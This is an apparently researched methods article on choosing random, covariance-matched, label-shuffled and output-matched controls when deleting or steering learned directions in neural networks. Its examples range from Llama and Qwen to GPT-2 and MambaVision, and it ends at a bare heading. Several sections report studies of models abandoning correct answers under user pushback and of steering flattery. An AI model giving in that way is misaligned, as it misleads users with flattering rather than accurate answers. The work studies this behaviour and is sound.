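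Jalal-Kamali argues that the random deletion was not inert, because it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies. The changed wording does show that the deletion had some effect, but a disturbance far smaller than the learned deletion could have changed as much. When a model always picks the most probable token, a tiny change can alter which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and everything after that token may then differ. In the capitulation study, merely storing numbers at lower precision changed the verdict on about one episode in ten.

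The random control shows that removing an arbitrary dimension at all 80 layers is not enough to stop Llama from asking questions. It does not show whether an equally large change in an unrelated direction would stop them.

The study's other results make that explanation less likely. Jalal-Kamali also added the learned direction at layer 40 at various strengths, testing on 50 requests. None of the replies were derails at strength −12, 40% were with nothing added, and 86% were at +12. The additions at −12 and +12 are the same size, so size alone can't explain their opposite effects. Off-task replies also count as derails, so if the deletion had simply broken the model, rambling replies should have raised the count.

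The evidence that the direction matters is therefore fairly good, though little of it comes from the random arm. It is less clear what the direction represents. A probe trained on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had written none of the replies, predicted the larger model's derails with 72% balanced accuracy, against 87% for the best probe on the larger model. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and the activations of both models reflect this. The deleted direction might represent "this request is unclear", "ask a question now", or a mixture of the two, and deleting any of these could reduce the number of clarifying questions.

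### A gate before the deletion

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) checks more carefully whether a learned direction is real before deleting it. Aamir and Bin Adil had already seen how easily a direction can appear where none exists. They asked small models trivia questions and then objected to the models' answers. They call it a flip when a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, a hold when it keeps the correct answer, and an abandonment when it drops the answer without committing to another.

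In a pilot with 52 episodes from 13 questions, a difference of means separated flips from holds in Qwen2.5-1.5B with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. That test scored the same episodes used to compute the direction, and the AUROC dropped to 0.53 when Aamir and Bin Adil scored each question with a direction learned only from the others. The first test was unreliable because the activations had 1,536 dimensions, about thirty for each episode, and with that many dimensions the averages of any two small groups differ somewhere. Holding out single episodes would not have been enough, because episodes about the same question share most of their text.

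Their follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, covers eight models, 568 questions and four kinds of objection (plain doubt, claims of authority, distress and appeals to what other people think), each with five wordings. For every question that produced both a flip and a hold, Aamir and Bin Adil subtracted the average hold activation from the average flip activation, then averaged these differences across questions. Comparing activations within each question keeps the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones.

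A direction passed their gate if it met two conditions, which they fixed before collecting any data:

- Its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70.
- That AUROC also exceeded the average from 20 runs with shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

Shuffling within each question broke only the link between activations and outcomes. Another direction, learned as a check on the whole procedure, separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models, so a failure at the gate does not mean that the method can't find directions.

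Only the three largest models passed: Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710). Most of the others cleared the shuffled-label threshold but fell short of 0.70, so their directions would have passed on statistical significance alone.

### Deleting a rejected direction

Aamir and Bin Adil then deleted the direction at every layer in two of the models that had passed. As a negative control, they did the same in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed. They reasoned that if deleting a rejected direction also changed the flip rate, the procedure would be disturbing models in some general way. They tested only on questions they had not used to learn the directions.

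| Model | AUROC at the gate | Questions | Flip rate before deletion | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the deletion removed about 27% of the flips. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction passes the gate predicts whether deleting it has an effect. They also conclude that the null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B justifies interpreting the larger model's result as the removal of a specific mechanism.

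The control can't support so strong a conclusion. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B extends down to −5.9, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, based on a rough calculation from their intervals.

More importantly, the rejected direction comes from a different model. Deleting it didn't change Qwen2.5-1.5B, but that tells us little about how Qwen2.5-7B would respond to a deletion of similar size along an unrelated direction. The study didn't delete random directions as a control in any model, or report how much of the activation each deletion removed.

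A rejected direction comes from real activations by the same method, so deleting it probably removes a more realistic amount than deleting a random one. But this one had beaten its shuffled-label threshold (0.632 against 0.580), so it may carry a little real information about capitulation, and deleting it might have a small real effect. The gate already requires directions learned from shuffled labels, and the researchers could have run a cleaner control by deleting some of those in Qwen2.5-7B itself.

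The claim that gate scores predict effects is based on only three models. If scores and effects were unrelated, the highest-scoring direction would still have the largest effect one time in three. The other two models are in the wrong order, since deleting the rejected direction reduced flips slightly, while deleting the one that barely passed did not. Qwen2.5-14B would have been a useful fourth case. The original plan required a deletion there, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it because of their spending limit, and they predict it would have no effect.

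The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. This shows a limit of the gate, since a direction can pass it even when deleting that direction doesn't have an effect that large. Despite the null effect, Llama may still use the direction normally and compensate when it is deleted.

### Measurement hazards

The effect in Qwen2.5-7B is small in absolute terms. With four objections for each of 150 questions, a drop of 4.8 points is about 29 fewer flips in 600 episodes. Details of the set-up matter a great deal for an effect this small.

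Numerical precision can also change the results. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model at two common lower precisions, only 88.4% and 89.6% of the verdicts matched those at full precision, so they used full precision throughout. A study that compared an edited model at one precision with an unedited one at another could find a difference of several points that the deletion did not cause.

The software that runs the model can also create differences. To edit activations during generation, the researchers needed a slower program than the one they used for their other tests. The two programs often produced different text from the same weights, so the researchers generated both arms with the slower one. On Llama-3.1-8B, its output fell into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% for the faster program. The loops were equally common in both arms (94 episodes each), so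 they shouldn't favour either, but the deletion test was run on a model that behaved unusually. Its flip rate before deletion was 21.2%, compared with 31.9% in the main behavioural tests, although the choice of questions may account for some of that gap.

A third problem is that all-layer deletion is active while the model gives its first answer, so it can change whether the model has a correct answer to abandon. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the deletion. This makes the comparison fair for those questions, but it excludes any questions where the deletion made the first answer wrong.

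A deletion could lower the flip rate without making a model firmer if it made the model vaguer and turned flips into abandonments. In Qwen2.5-7B, abandonment fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model seems to have kept more of its correct answers. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the outcomes, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of 200 episodes. All 200 came from the smaller models, so its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B is unknown.

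The most serious hazard is that the learned direction may partly encode how the user objects, such as the difference between "Are you sure?" and "That answer really upsets me". Each question was paired with each kind of objection only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 49 questions under plain doubt but not under an emotional appeal, and did the reverse on only 15. Deleting the direction could therefore reduce flips by making the model less sensitive to the kind of objection, without changing any representation of giving in.

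Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by learning a separate direction for each of the four kinds of objection. They argue that these directions should be close to perpendicular if the original direction mainly detected the kind of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, their cosines with one another ranged from 0.100 to 0.501, so the directions do overlap, but some pairs only weakly. The check is also flawed because it no longer compares flips and holds on the same question.

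### Moral directions without a random control

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) learned six directions, one for each category in Moral Foundations Theory, from moral sentences and matched neutral ones. The psychological theory divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness and loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson then deleted each direction at a single layer of OLMo-2 7B and used 48 prompts to measure how much worse the model's continuations became.

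Deleting a direction harmed continuations about its own category more than continuations about other categories. The gap grew from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14, on the study's own scale. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary because they include no random direction, so they can't separate a category-specific effect from the general effect of removing any stable direction.

The comparison across categories is partly a control, since equal damage to all six would produce no gap. But activations on prompts about care probably have a larger component along a direction learned from sentences about care. Deleting that direction would then change those activations more, and larger changes tend to do more damage. A rank-matched random control would not rule out this explanation for a gap.

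Deleting a direction at only one layer also makes the trend with depth harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the effect is strongest where the learned directions are most stable. But OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers, so the model has more layers in which to write the component back after a deletion at layer 4 than after one at layer 14. That alone might explain why the gap grows with depth. Repeating the deletion at every later layer would test this explanation.

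## What a random perturbation has to match

A random control rules out a rival explanation for the damage only if it reproduces the proposed cause. The controls described so far match the number of deleted directions or the length of the change. In 2024, experiments on GPT-2 small showed that two changes of equal length can still disturb the network by very different amounts, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others.

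### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

Researchers found the problem while studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild each activation from a few learned directions, with some error. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced GPT-2's activations with these reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. For comparison, Gurnee also moved each activation by the same distance in a random direction, with every direction equally likely.

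The measure was KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before the change (p) and after it (q), summed over the vocabulary:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero if the token probabilities don't change. If the probabilities of two tokens go from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40%, it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09. The most probable token stays the same, so counting correct answers would not reveal this change.

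In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random perturbations. This could mean that SAEs lose something important, but Gurnee also raised the possibility that a uniformly random direction is a bad baseline.

A few months later, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested a theory that predicts such gaps. If a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap slightly, and the network must suppress the resulting noise. It should therefore also suppress a random change, which spreads thinly over many concept directions, but not a change concentrated on a few.

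Rotating activations near the start of GPT-2, while keeping their length constant, barely changed the output until they had turned by about 40 degrees. This flat region is called a plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau around them. A real activation also left its plateau sooner when moved towards another real activation than when moved towards an artificial one.

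They had already noticed that uniformly random directions have unusually little effect, so they gave the artificial activations the mean and covariance of real ones. But a second flaw remained. Moving a fraction t of the way from an activation h to a target r gives

h' = h + t(r − h) = (1 − t)h + tr

Mixing r into h at t = 0.3 adds 30% of r but also shrinks every component of h by 30%. Part of the effect therefore comes from weakening the original activation, so this baseline isn't a fair comparison for any direction that doesn't also weaken it.

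Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the flaw by moving h along r₁ − r₂, the difference between two artificial activations that do not depend on h. Their second baseline was the difference between two unrelated real activations. They tested both at layer 6 on about two million tokens, with changes of length up to 101, where two real activations are typically about 82 apart. Directions that included −h changed the output more than directions that did not.

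In an earlier post on these experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) also measures the distance between the changed and original activations at the network's last layer. For small perturbations, this distance grows in proportion to their length, which makes it more predictable than KL divergence. However, it also counts changes that don't affect the prediction. At layer 6, directions that included −h had a larger effect on both measures.

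### Matching the covariance

To draw an artificial activation, one writes the covariance matrix Σ as LLᵀ, draws a list z of d independent normal numbers, and computes r = μ + Lz, where μ is the average activation. The difference between two draws is

r₁ − r₂ = L(z₁ − z₂)

The averages cancel, so the baseline amounts to drawing one random vector, stretching it along the directions in which activations vary most, and rescaling it to the chosen length.

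Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and a total variance of 1,000. Ten dimensions have a variance of 50 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 500. A uniformly random direction has about 1% of its squared length in those ten dimensions, and the variance along it averages 0.1% of the total. A covariance-matched direction has about half of its squared length in them, so the variance along it is over 2% of the total.

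Learned directions can be just as prominent. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Sophie Zhao scored 636 sentences from −5 for despair to +5 for peace and compassion, and fitted a linear probe to predict the scores from five models' representations. The learned directions held 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions held 0.049% to 0.259% on average. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction holds 1/d of the variance on average, so the low end fits Qwen2.5-3B, with 2,048 dimensions, and the high end fits MiniLM, with 384. In Qwen2.5-3B, the learned direction held about 98 times as much variance as a random one.

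Mean deletion removes the variance of activations along the deleted direction. The size of the resulting change grows with the square root of that variance, so deleting the learned direction in Qwen2.5-3B changes a typical activation about ten times as much as deleting a uniformly random direction. A covariance-matched random direction would narrow this gap without the researcher choosing a size by hand. Lee and Heimersheim only added directions, but their baseline would suit deletion experiments too.

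### Which findings survived

Lee and Heimersheim replicated Gurnee's finding that SAE reconstructions change the output far more than uniformly random moves of equal length. But covariance-matched moves also changed it far more than the uniformly random ones, and at layer 6 their effect was nearly the same as that of the reconstructions, so the errors no longer looked abnormal. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says that the effect disappears, which is a little too strong, because the reconstructions still did more damage than the covariance-matched moves at some layers and less at others.

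The claim about real activations was less well supported. Without −h, moving along the difference between two real activations had almost the same effect as moving along the difference between two artificial ones. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in that result. Subtracting h can't be the whole explanation, because both original directions included −h. Perhaps moving towards a real activation has more effect because it approaches a state the network can produce, whereas adding the difference between two activations may not.

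SAE directions also looked less important. All of them had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline. Directions from SAEs that use fewer directions per activation had the most effect. According to Lee's post, these may simply line up better with the high-variance directions. Lee and Heimersheim also expected SAEs trained to preserve the model's output to find more influential directions, but those SAEs did not. The two suspect that the directions these SAEs find are spread more evenly over the space, which would make them more like uniformly random ones.

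The plateau remained, but its explanation is still uncertain. A network that treats similar inputs alike should be insensitive to small changes whether or not it has a mechanism for correcting noise. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE directions to match several statistical and geometric properties of real ones. They behaved more like real activations than simpler mixtures did, but still had no plateau around them. A covariance-matched vector is therefore a better control than a uniformly random one, but it may still be an unnatural disturbance.

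### When the network damps small changes

In early 2026, researchers reported preliminary tests of learned directions in three larger models, Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They computed the differences in mean activations between English and Mandarin prompts, between Python and Haskell code, and between male and female versions of the same text, with thirty prompts on each side. They then took ten new prompts, rotated their activations at an early layer without changing the activations' length, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer.

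Small rotations in random directions had little effect, while rotations along a difference of means began to have an effect at much smaller angles. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated texts, so they already tended to lie in the high-variance parts of the space. SAE directions behaved much like these random ones. In Qwen 3-1.7B, rotating activations about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. The text began to change at a smaller angle, roughly where the later activations began to respond.

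Comparing learned and random directions at only one size of change can therefore mislead. Suppose a learned direction starts to affect the output at a length of 5, and random directions only at 30. At length 3, neither has an effect, so the learned direction looks unimportant. At length 20, only the learned direction has an effect. At length 60, both may break the model. A researcher who tests one length could reach any of three conclusions about the same direction. Shrinking a learned deletion to the size of a random one, as Khan and colleagues did with emotion directions, carries the same risk, because the smaller deletion might fall inside the plateau.

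If the learned direction has a larger effect than a random one in this comparison, that is good evidence that the network responds to the learned direction, but not that the direction represents the intended concept.

### Equal distance, unequal effect

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested directly whether moving activations by equal distances does equal damage. They moved activations in Pythia-410M by a distance δ in two ways. Scaling multiplied the activation by 1 ± δ/‖h‖, which changes its length but not its direction. Rotation kept the length and turned the activation towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle

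θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

When δ = 1, scaling multiplies an activation of length 20 by 0.95 or 1.05, and rotation turns it by about 2.9 degrees. They applied the change at every token in eight consecutive layers and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose from its original 4.107.

| Distance moved | Loss increase from scaling | Loss increase from rotation | Ratio before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
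| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

Each module in a transformer normalises its input, which removes most of the effect of scaling. Rotation still changes the normalised input. The difference between rotation and scaling also grew through the network. When both started at a distance of 5 from the original activations, the rotated activations were 123.8 away at the final layer and the scaled ones 38.9.

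The order reversed when Vardhan and Teja tested subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Accuracy started at 89.5%. Scaling by a distance of 5 lowered it to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9%. The loss result also reversed in another model, TinyLlama, where scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja suggest that this is because TinyLlama uses a different form of normalisation, RMSNorm. But RMSNorm also removes the overall length of the input, so the reason is still unclear.

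A rotation of 2.9 degrees did measurable damage in Vardhan and Teja's experiment, even though it is far inside the 40-degree plateau that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2. The most likely reason is that Heimersheim and Mendel changed one token at one layer, while Vardhan and Teja changed every token at eight layers. Deleting a direction throughout the network is more like Vardhan and Teja's intervention, so the random control should cover the same layers and positions as the deletion.

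Deletion rotates an activation as well as shortening it. In the earlier example, where the activation has length 100 and a component of 20 along v, deleting v turns the activation by arcsin(0.2) ≈ 11.5 degrees. Adding a perpendicular random vector of length 20 turns it by almost as much, 11.3 degrees. The effects differ much more when the component and the random vector both have length 80. Deletion then turns the activation by 53 degrees and leaves a length of 60, while the random addition turns it by 39 degrees and leaves a length of 128.

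A control can match the angle as well. Let ĥ be the unit vector along h, and r̂ a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The control replaces h with

‖h'‖(cos θ ĥ + sin θ r̂)

where h' is the activation after deletion and θ is the angle between h and h'. The result has the same length as h', the same angle to h and therefore the same distance from h. Matching all three is worth the trouble mainly for deletions that remove a large part of the activation.

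### Shuffling the labels

A learned direction differs from a random one partly because it comes from real data. Any method that averages or fits real activations tends to produce directions along which activations vary, even if the labels are meaningless. To test for this, the researcher shuffles the labels and learns a new direction from the same examples with the same method.

Zhao shuffled the scores among the sentences, fitted the probe to the shuffled scores and deleted the resulting direction. She then trained a new probe to predict the true scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true scores that the new probe explained.

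| Representation | No deletion | Learned direction deleted | Shuffled-label direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.791 | 0.499 | 0.789 |
| MiniLM | 0.634 | 0.262 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 0.781 | 0.273 | 0.776 |

The scores therefore mattered, and fitting a probe was not enough by itself to produce a direction whose deletion removed the information. However, the shuffled-label directions held much less variance than the learned ones, so the control deletion was smaller than the real one. Zhao also deleted the directions from stored vectors and measured what a new probe could predict, so the experiment shows where information about the scores lies but does not test whether any model uses it.

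*How Far Can You Steer?*, by Deepanshu Raj, uses shuffled labels to test behaviour. It adds learned directions to activations but never deletes them, so its results do not show that a behaviour depends on those directions. It covers seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each. For each behaviour, the model chooses between an answer that shows it and one that doesn't. The gain is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counted as positive if it moves the intended way.

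Raj fixed the layer and strength of each intervention before running three controls, with 20 random directions of each kind per intervention:

- The norm-matched control added uniformly random directions of the same length.
- The label-shuffled control swapped the positive and negative examples in each training pair with probability one half, averaged the differences, and rescaled the result to the same length.
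- The output-matched control adjusted the strength of random directions until they disrupted unrelated prompts about as much as the learned direction did.

Over 109 interventions, the learned directions produced an average gain of 0.124, or 12.4 percentage points. All three controls averaged close to zero.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely draws, and small pushes along them have roughly opposite effects, so the gains would nearly cancel even if each random direction had a large effect. The spread of the random results is more informative, so Raj also checked how often the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. It did in 105 of the 109 interventions against the norm-matched control, 92 against the output-matched control and 79 against the label-shuffled control. In Llama 3.1, it beat the label-shuffled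 control in only 17 of 32 interventions.

The label-shuffled control is harder to beat because it is built from the same activation differences as the learned direction. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in training pair i, the learned direction is the average of the dᵢ, and a shuffled direction is the average of εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. Shuffled directions therefore tend to lie along the dimensions in which the pairs differ most, much as covariance-matched directions tend to lie along those in which activations vary most.

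Controls made by flipping the signs of some pair differences can also contain the learned direction. In the extreme case, every pair differs by the same vector v. With four pairs, three plus signs and one minus sign give an average of v/2, which rescaling turns back into v. Three minus signs and one plus sign give −v. The control is then the learned direction half the time and its opposite the other half. The average gain across controls would be near zero, but half of them would perform exactly as well as the learned direction. Failing to beat this control may therefore mean that the training pairs are very consistent, which is no reason to doubt the direction.

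### Matching the disruption

Perturbations of equal length can cause unequal disruption, so Raj's third control matches disruption instead. For each behaviour, Raj measured the KL divergence that the learned direction caused on 48 prompts from the six other behaviours. Raj then looked for a strength at which each random direction caused a KL divergence within 10% of that value, and found one in 94.7% of attempts, but in only 82.0% for Mistral.

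This control addresses a common objection to interventions, that they change a behaviour only because they disturb the model in general. If two changes disturb unrelated prompts equally and only one increases flattery, general disturbance can't explain the difference. A deletion study could use the same method by lengthening random vectors until adding them harms performance on unrelated tasks as much as the deletion does.

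The match holds only for the prompts and measure the researcher chose. Equal KL divergence on 48 prompts does not guarantee equal damage to arithmetic or long replies. A random direction may also need to be much longer than the learned one to cause the same disruption, so the two would no longer match in size. A single random vector generally cannot match both size and disruption, so it makes sense to report the two controls separately, as Raj does.

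Raj also chose each layer and strength because the learned direction worked well there. The final tests used new examples, so overfitting to the validation data can't explain the gains. But Raj didn't choose layers and strengths to suit the random directions, and a stricter control would repeat the whole search for each one.

### How many random draws

Comparing one learned direction with one random direction shows little about how unusual the learned one is. A permutation p-value uses the whole set of draws:

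p = (1 + exceedances) / (1 + draws)

An exceedance is a random result at least as large as the learned one. The 1s in the formula count the learned result as one of the draws. If the learned result were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any rank among them, and the formula gives its chance of ranking at least that high. Zhao shuffled the scores 200 times to test whether probes could predict the true scores better than shuffled ones. The probes predicted the true scores better than every shuffled set, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005.

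With 20 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048. If one draw has an effect at least as large as the tested intervention's, the p-value rises to 2/21 ≈ 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 draws, and 0.001 takes at least 999. A researcher who tested 109 interventions and divided the 0.05 threshold equally among them would need at least 2,179 draws for each.

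For this reason, Raj warns that beating the 97.5th percentile of 20 draws is descriptive and not a calibrated significance test. The usual way of estimating that percentile puts it about halfway between the largest and second-largest result. A direction no better than random would exceed that point somewhere between 4.8% and 9.5% of the time, not 2.5%. Among 109 interventions, that would produce about 5 to 10 successes by luck. The observed counts of 79 to 105 are far higher, so the overall pattern is convincing even though each intervention alone is not. (The interventions are not independent, since many use the same direction at different strengths.)

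Testing many prompts does not make up for using few random directions. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, each test of a learned direction had one random direction as its control. The 50 requests in each half give a good estimate of what that one direction does, but they can't show how much other random directions would differ from it. With only one random direction, the permutation p-value can't fall below 1/2.

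Covariance-matched controls probably need more draws than uniformly random ones. In high dimensions, uniformly random directions all hold about the same small share of the variance. Covariance-matched directions depend heavily on a few high-variance dimensions, so one draw may affect the behaviour strongly while the next does not.

### What each control excludes

The table applies only if the learned intervention had a clearly larger effect than its control, over enough random draws and with both applied at the same layers and token positions.

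| Control | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-matched | Number of deleted directions | Deleting that many arbitrary directions is enough to cause the effect |
| Norm-matched, uniformly random | Length of the change | Any change of that length has the same effect |
| Angle-matched | Length of the change, angle turned and final length of the activation | Shortening and turning the activation that much is enough |
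| Covariance-matched | Length of the change and a preference for high-variance directions | Any equally long change along directions in which activations usually vary has the same effect |
| Label-shuffled, rescaled | Training examples, learning method and length of the change | The method produces equally effective directions from meaningless labels |
| Output-matched | Disruption of predictions on chosen unrelated prompts | General disruption of the model causes the effect |

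## When a perturbation of equal size does the same damage

Sometimes a size-matched control does as much damage as the deletion itself. Kousar and Zia (2026) report such a case from an image classifier in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They deleted whole blocks of the network instead of single directions, but the same control works for both because both kinds of deletion change the residual stream.

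### From directions to blocks

Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024) introduced the classifier in *MambaVision*. It has four stages, and the last two use two kinds of block to move information between parts of the image. Attention blocks work as they do in a transformer. Mamba blocks process the parts in sequence and carry a running summary from one to the next. In each of these two stages, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks.

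Each block adds its output x to the residual stream. To delete a block, Kousar and Zia replaced x at every position with its average x̄ over 256 reference images, which amounts to adding

Δ = x̄ − x

Mean deletion of a direction v also adds a vector, (m − h·v)v. This vector differs from Δ only in that it always lies along v, while Δ can point in any direction.

### Shuffled channels and flipped signs

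Kousar and Zia built their size-matched control, which they call a null, from Δ. Suppose Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), with one value per channel. The shuffled null puts the same values in a different order, such as (0, 2, 3, −1). Its length is still √14 ≈ 3.7, but the values are no longer in their original channels. Each block uses one random order for all images and positions.

Shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small, which might do unusual damage. The sign-flip null avoids this by keeping every value in its channel and reversing a random half of the signs, as in (3, 1, 0, −2). It is a weaker control because about half the channels still change exactly as they do in the real deletion.

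Both nulls keep the block's output x in the stream and add a scrambled change to it. The real deletion gives x + Δ = x̄, which removes everything specific to the image. If the deletion and a null do equal damage, losing the image-specific part of the block's output is no worse for the network than keeping the output and adding a disturbance of the same size.

The content effect C is the damage from the real deletion minus the damage from the null. If the deletion lowers accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and the null lowers it by 0.7, C is 0.3 points. A positive C shows that the direction of Δ matters as well as its length and location. As Kousar and Zia note, the reason may just be that later layers are more sensitive to that direction, so C measures "content" only in a loose sense.

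### What deleting one block costs

They tested three sizes of MambaVision, called T, S and B, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. For each block, they averaged the shuffled null over ten random orders.

MambaVision-T classifies 82.19% of the images correctly. Deleting one of its 12 blocks lowers accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled null lowers it by 0.35. The pooled content effect, the average of C over the blocks, is −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The effect is similar with the sign-flip null, at −0.005 points. Only the last attention block does significantly more damage when deleted (0.23 points) than when shuffled (0.04).

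Deleting the first attention block in the third stage causes the largest drop of any deletion, 1.13 points, but the block's shuffled null causes a drop of 1.29 points. The block also has the largest Δ, at about 30% of the length of the residual stream. A researcher who ran only deletions would call this block the most important in the network.

The location of the change matters too. Deletions in two blocks each change the stream by about 19% of its length, but the model loses 0.58 points from the one in an attention position and 0.08 from the one in a Mamba position. Kousar and Zia can't say whether attention blocks or the later positions in a stage are fragile, because the architecture always puts attention last.

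To check that the test could detect a content effect, they ran it on two image classifiers that use attention without Mamba. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T lowers it in stages, as MambaVision does. All figures except those in the last column are percentage points.

| Network | Average damage per block | Largest excess from real deletion | Largest excess from shuffled null | Pooled content effect | Content share |
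|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.016 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.010 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | +0.037 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.25 | +0.071 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 8.75 | −0.108 | 0.91 |

In DeiT-Small, a real deletion did up to 4.2 points more damage than its null, and in Swin-T up to 1.0 point more, so the test can detect content effects. The null can also do more damage than the deletion. Deleting the first layer of DeiT-Small did 1.4 points of damage, while shuffling the same change did 10.1.

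Positive and negative effects cancel in the pooled figure. DeiT-Small has single-layer effects of several points in both directions, yet its average is only −0.108. So the pooled result for MambaVision-T is informative only together with its individual block results, which are all small.

The number of random orders also mattered. The estimated content effect of Swin-T's first block was 1.65 points with one order but 0.32 with ten.

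### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The pooled content effect in MambaVision-T doesn't differ significantly from zero, but that alone doesn't show that real and shuffled deletions do equal damage. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a result can be non-significant because the effect is negligible or because the study is too small to detect it. With 500 images instead of 50,000, the interval for MambaVision-T would be about ten times as wide. The difference would probably still be non-significant, but the data would be compatible with a content effect nearly as large as the average damage.

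In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, rather than that there is no effect. The researcher chooses a margin below which an effect is too small to matter, then runs two tests, one against a positive effect at least that large and one against a negative effect at least that large. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

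Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes of combining this test with an ordinary significance test. With a margin of 0.10 points, all four occur among these content effects:

| Content effect | Significantly different from zero | Shown to be within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, pooled | No | Yes |
| MambaVision-B, pooled | Yes | Yes |
| Swin-T, pooled | Yes | No |
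| MambaVision-T, first Mamba block | No | No |

The result in the last row is inconclusive because the 95% interval for that block runs from −0.02 to +0.19. The 95% intervals for 11 of the 12 blocks in MambaVision-T extend beyond ±0.10 points. The study establishes equivalence for the average block, but not for each block separately.

Kousar and Zia set the margin after a pilot with one random order per block and before the runs with ten. They justify it mainly by the variation among the nulls. For a single block, the damage from different random orders has a typical standard deviation of 0.05 points and a typical range of 0.17, so a content effect under 0.10 is smaller than the difference that might exist between two equally valid nulls. The margin is also 30% of the average damage in MambaVision-T.

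This argument is reasonable for a single block but weaker for an average over 12 blocks, where much of that variation cancels. The pilot had also given the researchers some idea of the results. It therefore helps to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of language models' reports about their own computation. For MambaVision-T, that margin is 0.044 points, so the finding would hold under a much stricter margin than 0.10.

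The intervals account for the choice of images but not for differences between training runs. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) treat each training run as one observation when the claim is about a training method, because more test images can't reduce the variation between runs. In their example, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and they calculate that an 80% chance would require 12. Only one trained network of each MambaVision size is public, so the result concerns those networks and might not hold after retraining.

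### Scaling by the damage

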